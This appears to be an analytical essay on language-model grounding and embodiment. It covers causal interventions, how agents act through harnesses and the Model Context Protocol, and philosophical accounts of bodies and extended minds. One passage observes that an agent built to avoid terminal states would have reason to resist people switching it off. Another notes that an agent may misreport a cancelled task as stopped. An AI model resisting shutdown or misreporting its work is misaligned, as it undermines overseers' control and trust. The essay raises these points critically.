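Vision has a clearer advantage when nobody has written about the thing being viewed. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026) gave agents artificial pictures of alien creatures, rocks and artefacts that had no names. Each agent combined a text-only language model with a separate vision system and a memory that linked pictures to invented words. Pairs of agents looked at the same picture, and a round succeeded if both used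 the same word for it. In one run with five agents and five pictures, the group settled on one word for each picture within 200 rounds. Without the vision system, the agents would have had nothing to name. However, they only needed to tell the pictures apart to agree on a word, and they learned nothing about what an alien rock weighs or what happens if someone drops it.

The effects of other senses are less clear. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask whether hearing or smell would add anything to what language and vision provide, and how much sensory experience language already contains. If it contains a great deal, a model with extra senses may gain little over a text-only one on many questions. Xu and colleagues cite supporting evidence from studies in which people born blind represented colours much as sighted people do. Those people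 had other senses and ordinary bodies, though, so the studies show only that a person can do without one sense.

### Why acting can teach what watching cannot

Bisk and colleagues argue that even unlimited video would leave a gap in a model's understanding. Their example is whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make a better frisbee. A model that has only watched people is likely to fail, they say, because it has never thrown things to learn how speed and shape produce lift, and it cannot test a new idea by acting. A video of someone throwing plates would arguably settle this question, but when no suitable video exists, a learner that can act can choose which plate to throw. This is the main advantage of acting. Acting also removes an ambiguity that can remain even after a very large number of observations.

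Suppose a household keeps records of whether a fan and a lamp are on. When the fan is on, the lamp is on in 90 per cent of the records, and when the fan is off, the lamp is on in 10 per cent:

P(lamp on | fan on) = 0.9  
P(lamp on | fan off) = 0.1

One explanation is that the fan's switch also powers the lamp through a slightly unreliable connection. Another is that the two are on separate circuits, but the same person usually switches both on when she comes in and off when she leaves. Either situation can produce exactly these figures. A million more records of the same kind would make the percentages more precise without showing which explanation is right.

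The explanations disagree about what would happen if someone else set the fan's switch and left everything else alone. Statisticians write this as "do(fan on)" to distinguish it from merely finding the fan on. If the switch powers the lamp, the figures stay the same:

P(lamp on | do(fan on)) = 0.9  
P(lamp on | do(fan off)) = 0.1

If the person is responsible, setting the fan makes no difference to the lamp. Assuming the fan is normally on half the time, both probabilities are 0.5, because the lamp is also on half the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5).

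An agent can learn more about the wiring by setting the fan itself six times than from the million records. Suppose it tosses a coin each time to decide whether to set the fan on or off, and then checks the lamp. If the switch powers the lamp, the chance that the lamp matches the fan all six times is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. If the person controls the lamp, the chance is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. Six matches are therefore about 34 times as likely under the first explanation. If the lamp matches the fan only three times out of six, the result is about 21 times as likely under the second.

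The coin matters because acting does not help if the agent's choices depend on whatever else affects the lamp. If the agent turns on the fan only when the person comes home, it reproduces the pattern in the records. Watching fails here because the records leave out the person. Better records can sometimes replace an experiment. If these also showed who had touched each switch, one could look for times when somebody changed only the fan.

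None of this requires a physical body. An agent could run the test through a web-connected plug if it can set the fan and read the state of the lamp. Software allows many similar tests. An agent that suspects a setting of crashing a program can change only that setting and rerun the program. *Intelligence without Robots*, written in reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as real-world environments for research on agents, partly because experiments there are cheap.

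A body lets a person experiment physically. Someone who pushes a cup immediately feels how heavy it is and whether it slides. Bisk and colleagues point to evidence that young children have trouble transferring what they learn from books and tablets to the three-dimensional world. They also argue that people need knowledge of this world to understand language, and that much of it is intuitive and perhaps impossible to put into words. If they are right, an agent that receives every result as text would miss this intuitive knowledge, however many experiments it ran.

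### Experiments that other people wrote down

A defender of text-only models can reply that people have long performed experiments and written about them. Someone may report in a forum post that a lamp went out when they turned off the fan. A repair manual may include instructions to switch off one circuit at a time and note what stops working. Laboratory reports describe deliberate changes and their effects in detail. A model trained on such text has learned from many people's experiments without performing any itself.

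Sendra-Arranz and colleagues describe a more general version of this idea, the Collective World Model hypothesis, which holds that text contains the combined sensory and motor experience of everyone who has contributed to it, so language models gain an indirect grounding from it. *Language writ large* argues that models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, but it also suggests that constraints inherent in human language at scale may explain some of their coherence. Either idea could help explain how GPT-4 rated the role of the hands so well without having hands.

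The reply works well for general knowledge. A model can learn from text that a switch can control more than one device, that people often turn on several things when they enter a room, and that changing one thing at a time distinguishes these two explanations. It can use this knowledge to propose the coin test. But written experiments are an uneven sample, because people tend to report what surprised them and leave out what everyone already knows from handling things. This may be one reason the models did worst on movement.

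If nobody has written about a house's wiring, a text-only model can't know from its training whether the switch for a fan there also powers a lamp. It can estimate how often this happens and tell someone how to find out. To learn the answer for that house, it needs a person to flip the switch and report the result, or a connection that lets it flip the switch itself.

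## How does a language model act through tools, files and devices?

A language model outputs only tokens, even when it is connected to a fan's switch. The software around the model, called the harness, flips the switch. The harness supplies the model's context (everything the model receives as input when it produces its next token), executes its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a structured output that names a function and gives its arguments.

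### One turn of the loop

The harness first fills the context with the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool, which usually gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments. At the start of a task, the model often has only this information to work from. If a function is described as moving files but copies them instead, the model will plan as if the originals will disappear, at least until a result shows that they are still there.

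The model then produces tokens in the usual way. Its training has made it likely to write a call in a fixed format when a tool would help. Writing the call does not itself change the environment. If the harness discarded it, the call would have no more effect than a chat-only model writing "delete the old file".

Next, the harness reads and checks the call. It can confirm that the tool exists, that the arguments have the right form and that the user's settings allow the action. For a risky action, it may show the call to the user and wait for approval. Ordinary code performs these checks, so persuasive text from the model does not change their result. The developer decides how strict they are.

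If the call passes, the function runs and the harness adds the result to the context. Most results are text, such as a list of files or an error message. Some are images, such as screenshots. A model that accepts images converts these into vectors that sit alongside the vectors for the text. The harness then runs the model again on the longer context. The model may write another call. If it replies to the user without one, the loop normally ends. The harness can also end the loop after a set number of steps or when the task has cost too much.

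The model's parameters stay the same throughout a task as its context grows, so its record of what it has done is whatever the harness has kept there. During long tasks, many harnesses replace older text with a summary. If the summary omits a file's location, the file is still on the disk, but the model no longer has the location in its context.

### Archiving last month's invoices

Suppose a user asks an agent on 3 November 2026 to archive last month's invoices. The agent can use three tools, `list_files`, `create_folder` and `move_files`. The messages below follow the format in *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools and data to language models. They omit some fields that every real request must include, such as the protocol version.

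The context contains this description of the third tool:

```json
{
  "name": "move_files",
  "description": "Move files into an existing folder",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "files": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } },
      "destination": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["files", "destination"]
  }
}
```

The request is ambiguous. To work out that "last month" means October, the model needs today's date, which it cannot get from its training, so the harness has to supply it. "Archive" might mean moving the files, copying them or compressing them. The agent could ask the user, but first it calls `list_files` on the folder `invoices`, which returns four filenames, three with October dates and one with a November date. It also finds that earlier months have their own folders under `archive`, which suggests what the user means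 by "archive".

The model now writes the name `move_files` and the arguments. Software in the harness wraps them in a message and sends it:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 6,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "move_files",
    "arguments": {
      "files": [
        "invoices/2026-10-02_paper.pdf",
        "invoices/2026-10-14_hosting.pdf",
        "invoices/2026-10-29_courier.pdf"
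      ],
      "destination": "archive/2026-10"
    }
  }
}
```

The call has the right form, but it fails:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 6,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Folder archive/2026-10 does not exist. Moved 0 files."
      }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

Here `complete` means only that the server has finished answering, and `isError` shows that the tool failed. The Model Context Protocol specification distinguishes this failure from a protocol error, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. It recommends passing tool failures to the model, which can often correct them and try again. This message is helpful because it names the missing folder and makes clear that nothing moved. If it had said only "operation failed", the agent would have to check whether any files had moved before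 trying again.

The agent calls `create_folder`, repeats the move and gets back "Moved 3 files." It could stop there, but instead it calls `list_files` on the new folder. The content of that result is:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "text",
    "text": "2026-10-02_paper.pdf\n2026-10-14_hosting.pdf\n2026-10-29_courier.pdf"
  }
]
```

It also lists `invoices`, finds only the November file, and tells the user which three invoices it moved and where they are now. The two listings are better evidence than "Moved 3 files" because they show the folders after the move, while that message is only the move function's output. They do not prove that the agent did what the user wanted. If an October invoice arrived on 1 November and the user saved it under that date, it is still in the old folder. The agent would have to open the November file and read the date on the invoice to find this out.

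### Hosts, clients and servers

Before MCP, developers generally had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a service. The newsletter article *MCP* gives the example of ten applications and a hundred tools, which could require a thousand connectors. With a common standard, each application and tool only needs to support that standard, so 110 implementations are enough. *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* ("MCP is no longer anything special"), an article on the Japanese technology site ITmedia, describes this as a change from n × m to roughly n + m.

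Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop. It keeps the conversation, connects to the model and enforces the user's permissions, so it does most of what this report has attributed to the harness. A server is a program that gives access to a resource, like a folder on the same computer or a company's database. The host runs a separate client to communicate with each server.

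A server is not supposed to read the whole conversation or inspect other servers. In the invoice example, the file server receives filenames and a destination, but not the user's request. Text can still pass between servers through the model, since results from all of them end up in the same context.

Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts, which differ mainly in who controls their use. The model calls tools, the application attaches resources such as the contents of a file, and the user picks prompts, which are ready-made templates often listed in a menu. An accounting server might offer `move_files` as a tool, the firm's filing rules as a resource and "close the month" as a prompt.

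The client sends a `tools/list` request to find out which tools a server has. The server returns their names, descriptions and argument formats, along with a hint about how long the list will stay current. The list can depend on the user's permissions, so someone who may only read files might be offered `list_files` but not `move_files`. Servers can also attach notes about a tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data. Clients must treat these notes as untrusted unless they trust the server, because the format doesn't guarantee that the notes are accurate.

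The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. One application that uses MCP may therefore ask before moving each invoice, while another never asks.

### The specification of 28 July 2026

Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that MCP was originally designed for one application talking to a program on the same computer. Under the previous specification, of 25 November 2025, a client and server began with a handshake to exchange protocol versions and lists of features. Over the web, the server could also issue a session identifier, which the client had to repeat in every later request.

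This caused trouble for companies that ran many copies of a server to handle heavy traffic. They had to send each client back to the copy that had started its session, or share session records among all the copies. The maintainers therefore removed the handshake and the protocol's sessions. According to the change list from Model Context Protocol (2026), every request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can send a `server/discover` request to get a list of the server's features in advance.

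The maintainers call the new protocol stateless, but the term describes only the messages, not the environment. After the connection closes, the invoices are still in their new location.

**Handles.** Some tasks span several calls, such as filling a shopping basket or using an open browser window. For these, the server now returns an identifier, or handle, which the model includes in later calls. In the specification's example, `create_basket` returns `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model passes this string to `add_item`. The server stores the basket's contents under that handle. It should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the basket, since someone without permission could know the handle.

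The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reports that handles worked better than hidden session state because the model can see them and pass them between tools, but it gives no measurements. Handles also require the model to keep track of state that software used to track. If the harness summarises the context and drops the handle, the model can no longer reach the basket, and if there are two baskets, the model may use the wrong one. ITmedia adds that the context will fill up as the work goes on if applications carry intermediate results through the conversation instead of storing them elsewhere and passing only a handle.

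A server sometimes needs an answer from the user before it can finish a call. It now returns a result of type `input_required` containing the question, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to ask users before a query deletes data.

**Long-running tasks.** A call that takes an hour would tie up a connection, and many connections time out long before that. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension in which the server immediately returns a task identifier. The client then checks periodically whether the task is working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled. If the client crashes, it can use the same identifier to resume.

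A client can also ask to cancel a task, but the server only has to acknowledge the request and may carry on working. An agent that tells its user "I've stopped the backup" as soon as it gets the acknowledgement may be wrong. It needs to check the task's status first, and even if the task has stopped, some of the backup may already exist.

**Authorization.** MCP does not require servers to use authorization. For servers that do use it and are reached over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. The application receives a token that lists what it may do. With a token for `files:read`, the agent could list the invoices, but if it tried to move them, the server would refuse and return an error indicating that `files:write` was needed. The client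 could then ask the user for the extra permission. Each token is valid for only one server, and servers must reject tokens meant for others.

The July revision tightened how clients obtain tokens. When a response identifies the authorization server that issued it, the client must check that it expected that server. Clients must also keep credentials from different issuers separate. These rules make it harder for an attacker to trick a client into confusing two authorization servers. They don't help decide whether an action is a good idea, since a token that lets the agent move October's invoices also lets it move November's.

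**Deprecated features.** The maintainers have marked several features for eventual removal:

| Feature | What it does | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | Tells a server which folders it should work in | Folder names in tool arguments or server settings |
| Sampling | Lets a server ask the host's model to generate text | A direct connection from the server to a model provider |
| Logging | Sends a server's log messages through MCP | Standard logging software |
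| HTTP+SSE | An older way of carrying messages over the web | Streamable HTTP |
| Dynamic Client Registration | Lets a client register itself with an authorization server | A published document that identifies the client |

Jaiswal explains that sampling made it hard to reason about trust, because a server that was supposed to serve the application could call back into the application's model. All these features still work for now. The new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

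Existing software is also moving to the new version gradually. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, clients built with the official TypeScript toolkit still use the 2025 handshake by default. Developers can choose a setting that tries the new version first and falls back to the old one.

### Who uses MCP and who governs it

David Soria Parra proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic released it as open-source software on 25 November that year, as Soria Parra and Delimarsky recount in *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026). OpenAI announced its support in March 2025, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services followed.

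Downloads of the MCP toolkits rose from more than 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. The July 2026 release announcement put downloads at close to 500 million a month, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, put them at over 400 million. Download counts don't measure how many people use MCP, because automated systems often download the same toolkit again each time they build or test a program.

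Counts of tool calls are closer to actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. The post does not give the January number, and OpenAI was making connected tools easier to find during the same period. Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, reported in July that agents made nearly 20 per cent of its monthly interactive queries. That figure is more informative because it compares agents with people using the same product, though it covers only one company.

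Anthropic no longer owns the Model Context Protocol. It donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up within the Linux Foundation. The donation was announced on 9 December 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services was its chair in February 2026 (Nalley, 2026).

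A group of maintainers, not the board, decides what goes into the specification after reviewing proposals that anyone can submit. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the two lead maintainers are Soria Parra and, since April 2026, Den Delimarsky, who works at Anthropic. The wider group of core maintainers includes Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services. So although Anthropic has given up ownership, it still has considerable influence over the technical work. Delimarsky and Soria Parra explain in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) that the maintainers plan to publish two specifications a year from now on.

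### Functions, shells, screens and devices

An agent can act without MCP through direct function calling, where a developer writes the tool descriptions into an application and the application's own code runs the functions. The model may see the same description of `move_files` and write the same call as it would with MCP. It observes whatever the function returns and can change whatever the function changes. The difference matters mostly to developers, who must write more code to use the function in another application.

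Shell access gives the agent one very general tool, the command line that programmers use to control a computer. To archive the invoices, the model could write:

```
mv invoices/2026-10-*.pdf archive/2026-10/
```

The agent can read any file and change anything that its account has permission to, and it can write new programs when no existing one will do. A command returns any text it prints and a numerical code that shows whether it succeeded. When `mv` works, it normally prints nothing, so the agent needs a second command to see where the files are. If the archive already contains a file with the same name, `mv` will usually overwrite it without asking, whereas the developer of `move_files` could have made that tool refuse to overwrite files.

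Agents can also use a screen, mouse and keyboard. The harness takes a screenshot, the model answers with an action such as a click at certain coordinates, and the harness performs it and takes another screenshot. This works with almost any program a person can use, including old accounting software that has no connector. But the agent sees only what is in the screenshot. If a list of invoices continues below the edge of the window, the agent has to scroll to see the rest. A pop-up may also appear after the screenshot and receive the click. Some harnesses add a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen, which programs provide for blind users' screen readers.

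An agent can operate a phone in the same way, with taps and swipes instead of clicks. If the owner allows it, the agent can also access the phone's location, camera or messages directly through a bridge, which is software that passes commands to a device and returns its readings. Direct access is often more reliable than finding the right icon, but it makes it easier for a mistake to affect other people. The owner can move a misplaced photo back, but a text sent to the wrong person may be read before anyone notices.

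Home devices commonly connect through a hub, which keeps a record of each device and sends it commands. An agent can use the hub to turn on a lamp and then check the lamp's state. A state of "on" may mean only that the switch is on, and the room will still be dark if the bulb has burnt out. With a light sensor or a camera, the agent could check whether the room is lit.

Laboratory instruments raise the same difficulty with more at stake. An agent might tell a pipetting robot to move 50 microlitres of a sample into a dish, then use another instrument to measure how much light passes through the dish. If the sample tube was empty and the robot cannot detect liquid, it may still report success. The light measurement might reveal the problem, or the agent might mistake it for a real result. If the sample does reach the dish and mixes with something else, the agent cannot separate them again.

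MCP can carry any of these kinds of access, since a server's tools can operate a shell, a browser or a machine. Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe ROS MCP, which connects agents to robots that already run on the Robot Operating System, a common set of robotics software, without changing the robots' code. They also mention Stack-chan, a small desk robot that acts as its own MCP server. To know what an agent that uses MCP can do, one therefore has to look at the tools behind the server and the permissions they run with.

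### Chat-only models and agents compared

Agents vary widely in how much they can change. An agent that can only search the web gets feedback and reads text from strangers but changes very little, while one with a shell and a company's passwords can change a great deal. The right-hand column below describes an agent that can both read from its environment and write to it.

| | Chat-only model | Agent |
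|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Learns what happened only if the user reports it | Receives listings, errors, screenshots and sensor readings after its own actions |
| Lasting effects | Changes nothing outside the conversation unless a person acts on its words | Can move files, send messages, spend money or run machines |
| Reversibility | The user can reject a bad answer before acting on it | Can move an invoice back, but may be unable to recall a message or recover a used sample |
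| Permissions | Needs no access to the user's accounts | Can do whatever its accounts and tokens allow, subject to any approvals the harness requires |
| Memory | Has the current conversation and any notes the application supplies | Can also write files or database entries and read them in later tasks |
| Exposure to outside text | Reads what the user types or pastes | Also reads web pages, emails, files and tool descriptions, any of which may contain instructions from someone else |

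## Does acting through software count as embodiment?

An agent that archives invoices observes and changes its surroundings without eyes or hands. One could say that software is its body, that it has no body and so lacks something important, or that it doesn't need one. Ma and Narayanan (2026) defend the last view in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They argue that an intelligent system's symbols must be connected to something outside them, but that software can provide this connection.

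A good deal depends on their definitions. An agent is anything that senses and acts in an environment through a continuous loop. Grounding gives symbols consistent, causal values based on things that exist outside the symbols, which is close to referential grounding. Embodiment means spatial presence in the physical world. For intelligence, they took five established definitions, such as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and looked for properties that would together satisfy all five. They settled on four:

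- **Motivation** needs grounding, because an agent with a goal has to rank some states of the environment above others, and symbols alone have no ranking.
- **Prediction** does not need it. Language models predict text very well from statistical patterns.
- **Understanding causality** needs it, because the agent has to act in an environment with consistent rules and see what changes.
- **Learning from experience** needs it, because the agent has to tell good results from bad ones.

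Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence does not require a body, because a system can have all four without one. They also conclude that intelligence requires grounding, because prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions.

The conclusion about grounding is the weaker of the two. A chess program ranks positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, and a win is defined entirely by the rules of the game. Either the board counts as a reality outside the program's symbols, which makes grounding very easy to achieve, or it doesn't, and the program pursues a goal without grounding.

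### Earning money online

Ma and Narayanan illustrate their view with an imagined agent that has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. The agent is a language model on a server, where it uses files as memory and writes code to make its own tools. It might sell code fixes or charge for access to small programs, compare the average returns, and do more of whatever pays best. A human transfers money, completes identity checks and gets past tests designed to keep out bots, but only follows instructions, so all the ideas have to come from the agent.

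The example makes it plausible that planning and running a business online doesn't require a body of one's own. But the agent still relies on someone else's body, bank account and legal identity. If it told the human to post a parcel, the two together would be acting in the physical world. Ma and Narayanan could reply that the intelligence is in the planning, as it is when a manager directs other people's work. They assume that the agent is implemented optimally, so the example isn't evidence that existing agents could run a business this way.

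According to a footnote, computing and energy are so abundant that running the agent costs almost nothing. Suppose instead that the agent starts with $300, spends $40 a day on computing and earns $25 a day. It would lose $15 a day and have to stop after 20 days. Living things are always at risk of running out of what they need to keep going, and some critics think this is why they have minds.

### Computers take up space

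One objection to calling software disembodied is that it runs on physical machines. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues write in *A Blind Spot for Large Language Models* (2024) that if ChatGPT has a body, it is hardware "made of metal, plastic, and silicon".

Ma and Narayanan reply that computers are Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can perform any other's calculations, so replacing a computer's hardware need not change the result. They infer that physical form is part of the implementation, not the computation.

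This shows only that a program doesn't need any particular hardware. It still needs some hardware, just as a letter needs a courier even though any courier will do. The reply also concerns only which output a program gives for an input, but an agent's success can depend on when the output arrives. If a slow computer takes ten minutes to fill in a form that expires after five, the agent fails even though its answers are right.

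The reply also proves too much. An engineer can move a warehouse robot's control program to a different computer, and nobody would say that the robot had lost its body. If the robot is embodied because its wheels and cameras are in the warehouse, then embodiment depends on the equipment through which the program senses and acts. By that test, an agent that archives invoices has no body, but one that turns on a lamp and checks a light sensor has a small part of one.

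The same test explains why hardware is an odd candidate for a body. An agent doesn't normally sense the chips that run the model, and it doesn't act by moving them. The chips might be in Oregon while the agent works on files on a laptop in Leeds. So Ma and Narayanan may be right that the agent is disembodied, but not because computers are Turing machines.

Their definition of embodiment also makes their conclusion less contentious than it sounds. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, points out that chairs and tables have physical bodies too. People who think intelligence needs a body usually mean a body that does something for its owner, and they can agree that merely taking up space isn't necessary. Ma and Narayanan's claim is about what is possible in principle. They concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and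 consistent digital environment is hard to build.

### Having something at stake

The most demanding accounts of embodiment start from biology. Ziemke traces them partly to Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell makes the membrane that holds it together, and the membrane lets the cell keep producing. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars, while its own machines come from other factories. According to Ziemke, engineers cannot put a living thing's autonomy into a machine from outside, though he leaves open that future self-repairing materials might allow artificial systems of this kind.

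A cell will die if it gets too little sugar or too much poison, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else wants. This gives the cell a point of view, at least in a minimal sense. A language-model agent gets its goals from its training and its user, and loses nothing itself if the invoices it is processing disappear. Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann hold a view of this kind, which Downes, who rejects it, summarises as basing cognition on embodiment, participation and precariousness. A precarious system is always at risk of failing to keep itself going.

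Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to make these ideas programmable in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They call an agent sensitive to a state of its environment if that state can change how the agent senses, chooses or acts. For example, a simulated creature might lose its sight unless it finds food. They call an agent mortal if it can end up in a terminal state, where it can no longer act and nobody resets it.

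A mortal agent has reason to keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure these options with empowerment, roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. If each action reliably has one outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent with eight possible outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In a terminal state, every action leads to the same outcome, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

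They argue that an agent under this pressure would learn causal models that work in new situations and come to protect others because its own options depend on them. This is a proposal for research, and the argument about care is open to doubt. An agent that tries to avoid terminal states also has a reason to resist people who want to switch it off permanently.

Christov-Moore and colleagues grant that even ordinary simulated agents have "a formal level of embodiment", since what happens in the simulation changes how they behave. A software agent can be slightly more embodied than that. If its harness is on the same computer as its shell, a careless command could delete the harness and leave the agent unable to act. But the model's parameters are usually on the provider's servers, and the user can reinstall the harness. Someone could also restart the agent that ran out of money. Neither agent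 is mortal as long as people keep copies and are willing to use them.

Ma and Narayanan answer the biological accounts by treating survival as a goal so difficult that only intelligent things achieve it. A sufficiently difficult digital goal could then replace it. This seems right if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, because people also show intelligence when they solve crosswords. But biological accounts are also meant to explain why anything matters to a system, and a difficult goal set by somebody else does not explain that. Ma and Narayanan allow that "an uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent. Someone could agree with them about intelligence and still think that only living things care about anything.

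An awkward consequence of the biological view is that a bacterium counts as a thinker of some sort while the most capable software agent does not. Ziemke, who has developed a version of the view, admits that equating life with cognition avoids the question of what makes human thought special.

*Sense-Making Reconsidered* raises a related problem for enactivists, who have long held that competent use of language requires a living being to which things matter. Language models use language competently, so either they have a perspective or competence doesn't require one. The paper recommends accepting that models have a perspective and a "technologically-mediated embodiment", because otherwise it is unclear why lived experience should be essential to human thinking. But two systems can acquire the same skill in different ways. A calculator multiplies without understanding numbers, yet understanding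 still matters to how people do arithmetic. Models may likewise have learned from people's writing what those people learned through lived experience.

### When a loop is enough

The least demanding accounts of embodiment require only that a system and its environment affect each other. Ziemke quotes a definition by Quick and colleagues under which a system X is embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist, some possible states of E can disturb X and some possible states of X can disturb E. Their example is an outcrop of granite in Antarctica, which counts as embodied because the wind disturbs the rock and the rock disturbs the flow of air.

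Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, argues that existing definitions of embodiment fail to exclude trivial cases. He proposes that an embodied system must have gained competence in the environment where it developed. The environment need not be physical, and he thinks a computer program could qualify if it organised itself instead of following an explicit design. By this standard, a model that learned to use a command line by trial and error has a better claim to be embodied there than a chat model just connected to one.

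A stronger case for the loop of acting and sensing is that it gives an agent much of what a body gives an animal, including a limited viewpoint and feedback that depends on its own movements. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a software robot that acts through commands for moving files and sending mail, and senses through early internet search services. *Intelligence without Robots* reports that work on such a robot raised the problems of planning with incomplete information and of mixing planning with action. Today's agents face these problems too, since they see one folder or screen at a time, have to move to see more, and cannot undo everything they do. *Noosemia* (2025) calls this loop an extremely simple form of "digital enaction".

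Still, some bodies help in ways that a loop of action and feedback alone does not. Ziemke describes a wheeled robot with two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears. The spacing made it easier to pick out certain sound frequencies, so the robot needed less internal processing. A software agent's tools can also save it work, for instance by returning a sorted list, but it has no bodily shape to reduce its processing.

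It is also unclear what the word "embodied" adds if every agent in a loop qualifies. Ziemke quotes Stan Franklin, who held that software "with no body in the usual physical sense" must still be embodied by being coupled to its environment. Ma and Narayanan would call the same software disembodied but grounded through interaction. These views differ far more on how to use the word "embodied" than on what to build.

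### Otto's notebook and an agent's notes

Even without a body, an agent might have a mind that includes things outside the model. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that thinking can take place partly outside the head. Tetris players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape mentally, but only about 300 to choose the button and rotate the shape on the screen. They use the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant performed the same rotation, we would call it thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no reason not to call it thinking when a button does it.

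Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to visit a museum, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga wants to visit the same museum and remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. They also say that a twin of Otto with the same brain, whose notebook lists 51st Street, has a different belief.

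They list four features of Otto's case:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. They think the internet would usually fail to meet several of these conditions, but that some files on a person's computer might qualify.

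An agent's notes can create a case much like that of Otto's twin. Suppose two agents use the same model, but one has a note that the October invoices are in `archive/2026-10` and the other has a note that they are in `archive/october`. When asked for the invoices, they open different folders, although the model's parameters are identical. If either agent has a belief about where the invoices are, that belief seems to belong to the model and its notes together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a system can have a capacity that the model alone lacks, so a claim about what an "LLM" can do has to specify whether it concerns the model or the system.

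The notes can meet the conditions only if the agent reads them. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) gave agents with a limited context a memory store for a six-turn task about a trip. Without the store, the agents recalled none of five facts. With it, they recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 on average, depending on the model. They saved up to 17 items but searched the store only once in each run, and every fact they missed was in the store. Mainen argues in *The Library Theorem* (2026) that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system from the model alone, but only if it consults the files.

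A developer can fix this by having the harness check the notes before every action. Khan and Lipizzi did so with a list of past actions, varying the speed of the store that held it while fixing the time allowed for memory in each turn. Agents repeated none of 12 actions with the fastest store and an average of 7.2 when each lookup took 110 milliseconds. The slower speed didn't allow even one lookup in the time available, so the experiment compares having a memory with having none.

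The environment can also act as a memory when the agent writes no notes. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports this for agents trained by trial and error that were not trying to store anything. In the invoice example, the agent used the existing archive folders as a reminder of how the user files things.

A shell is more like the button that rotates pieces in Tetris. An agent that sorts a copy of a customer list to put duplicate names next to each other has changed a file in order to think. The case for the browser is weaker, because strangers write most of what it shows and an agent that accepted it automatically would be easy to deceive.

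Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the whole approach, arguing that a close connection between a thinker and a resource does not make the resource part of the thinking. A kitchen can be essential to a cook without being part of the cook. Khan and Lipizzi accept that measurements can't settle this, and claim only that a fast enough store can do the same job as the context. That is usually enough for predicting what an agent will do, since one has to know what is in its notes whether or not they count as part of its thinking.

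### Tools that become part of a body

Otto's notebook may be part of his mind without being part of his body. Tom Froese, an enactivist, argues in *Tool-use Leads to Bodily Extension, but not Bodily Incorporation* that using a tool extends a person's body without making the tool part of it. De Preester and Tsakiris (2009), in *Body-extension versus body-incorporation*, explain a similar distinction by whether a person feels the object belongs to their body. A person with a successful prosthetic leg can come to feel that the leg is theirs, and this reorganises their internal model of their body. Someone who picks up a hammer can reach further but does not feel that the hammer is part of them. Froese (2014), in *Bio-machine hybrid technology*, suggests that people might incorporate a device more easily if it worked on the same principles as living things.

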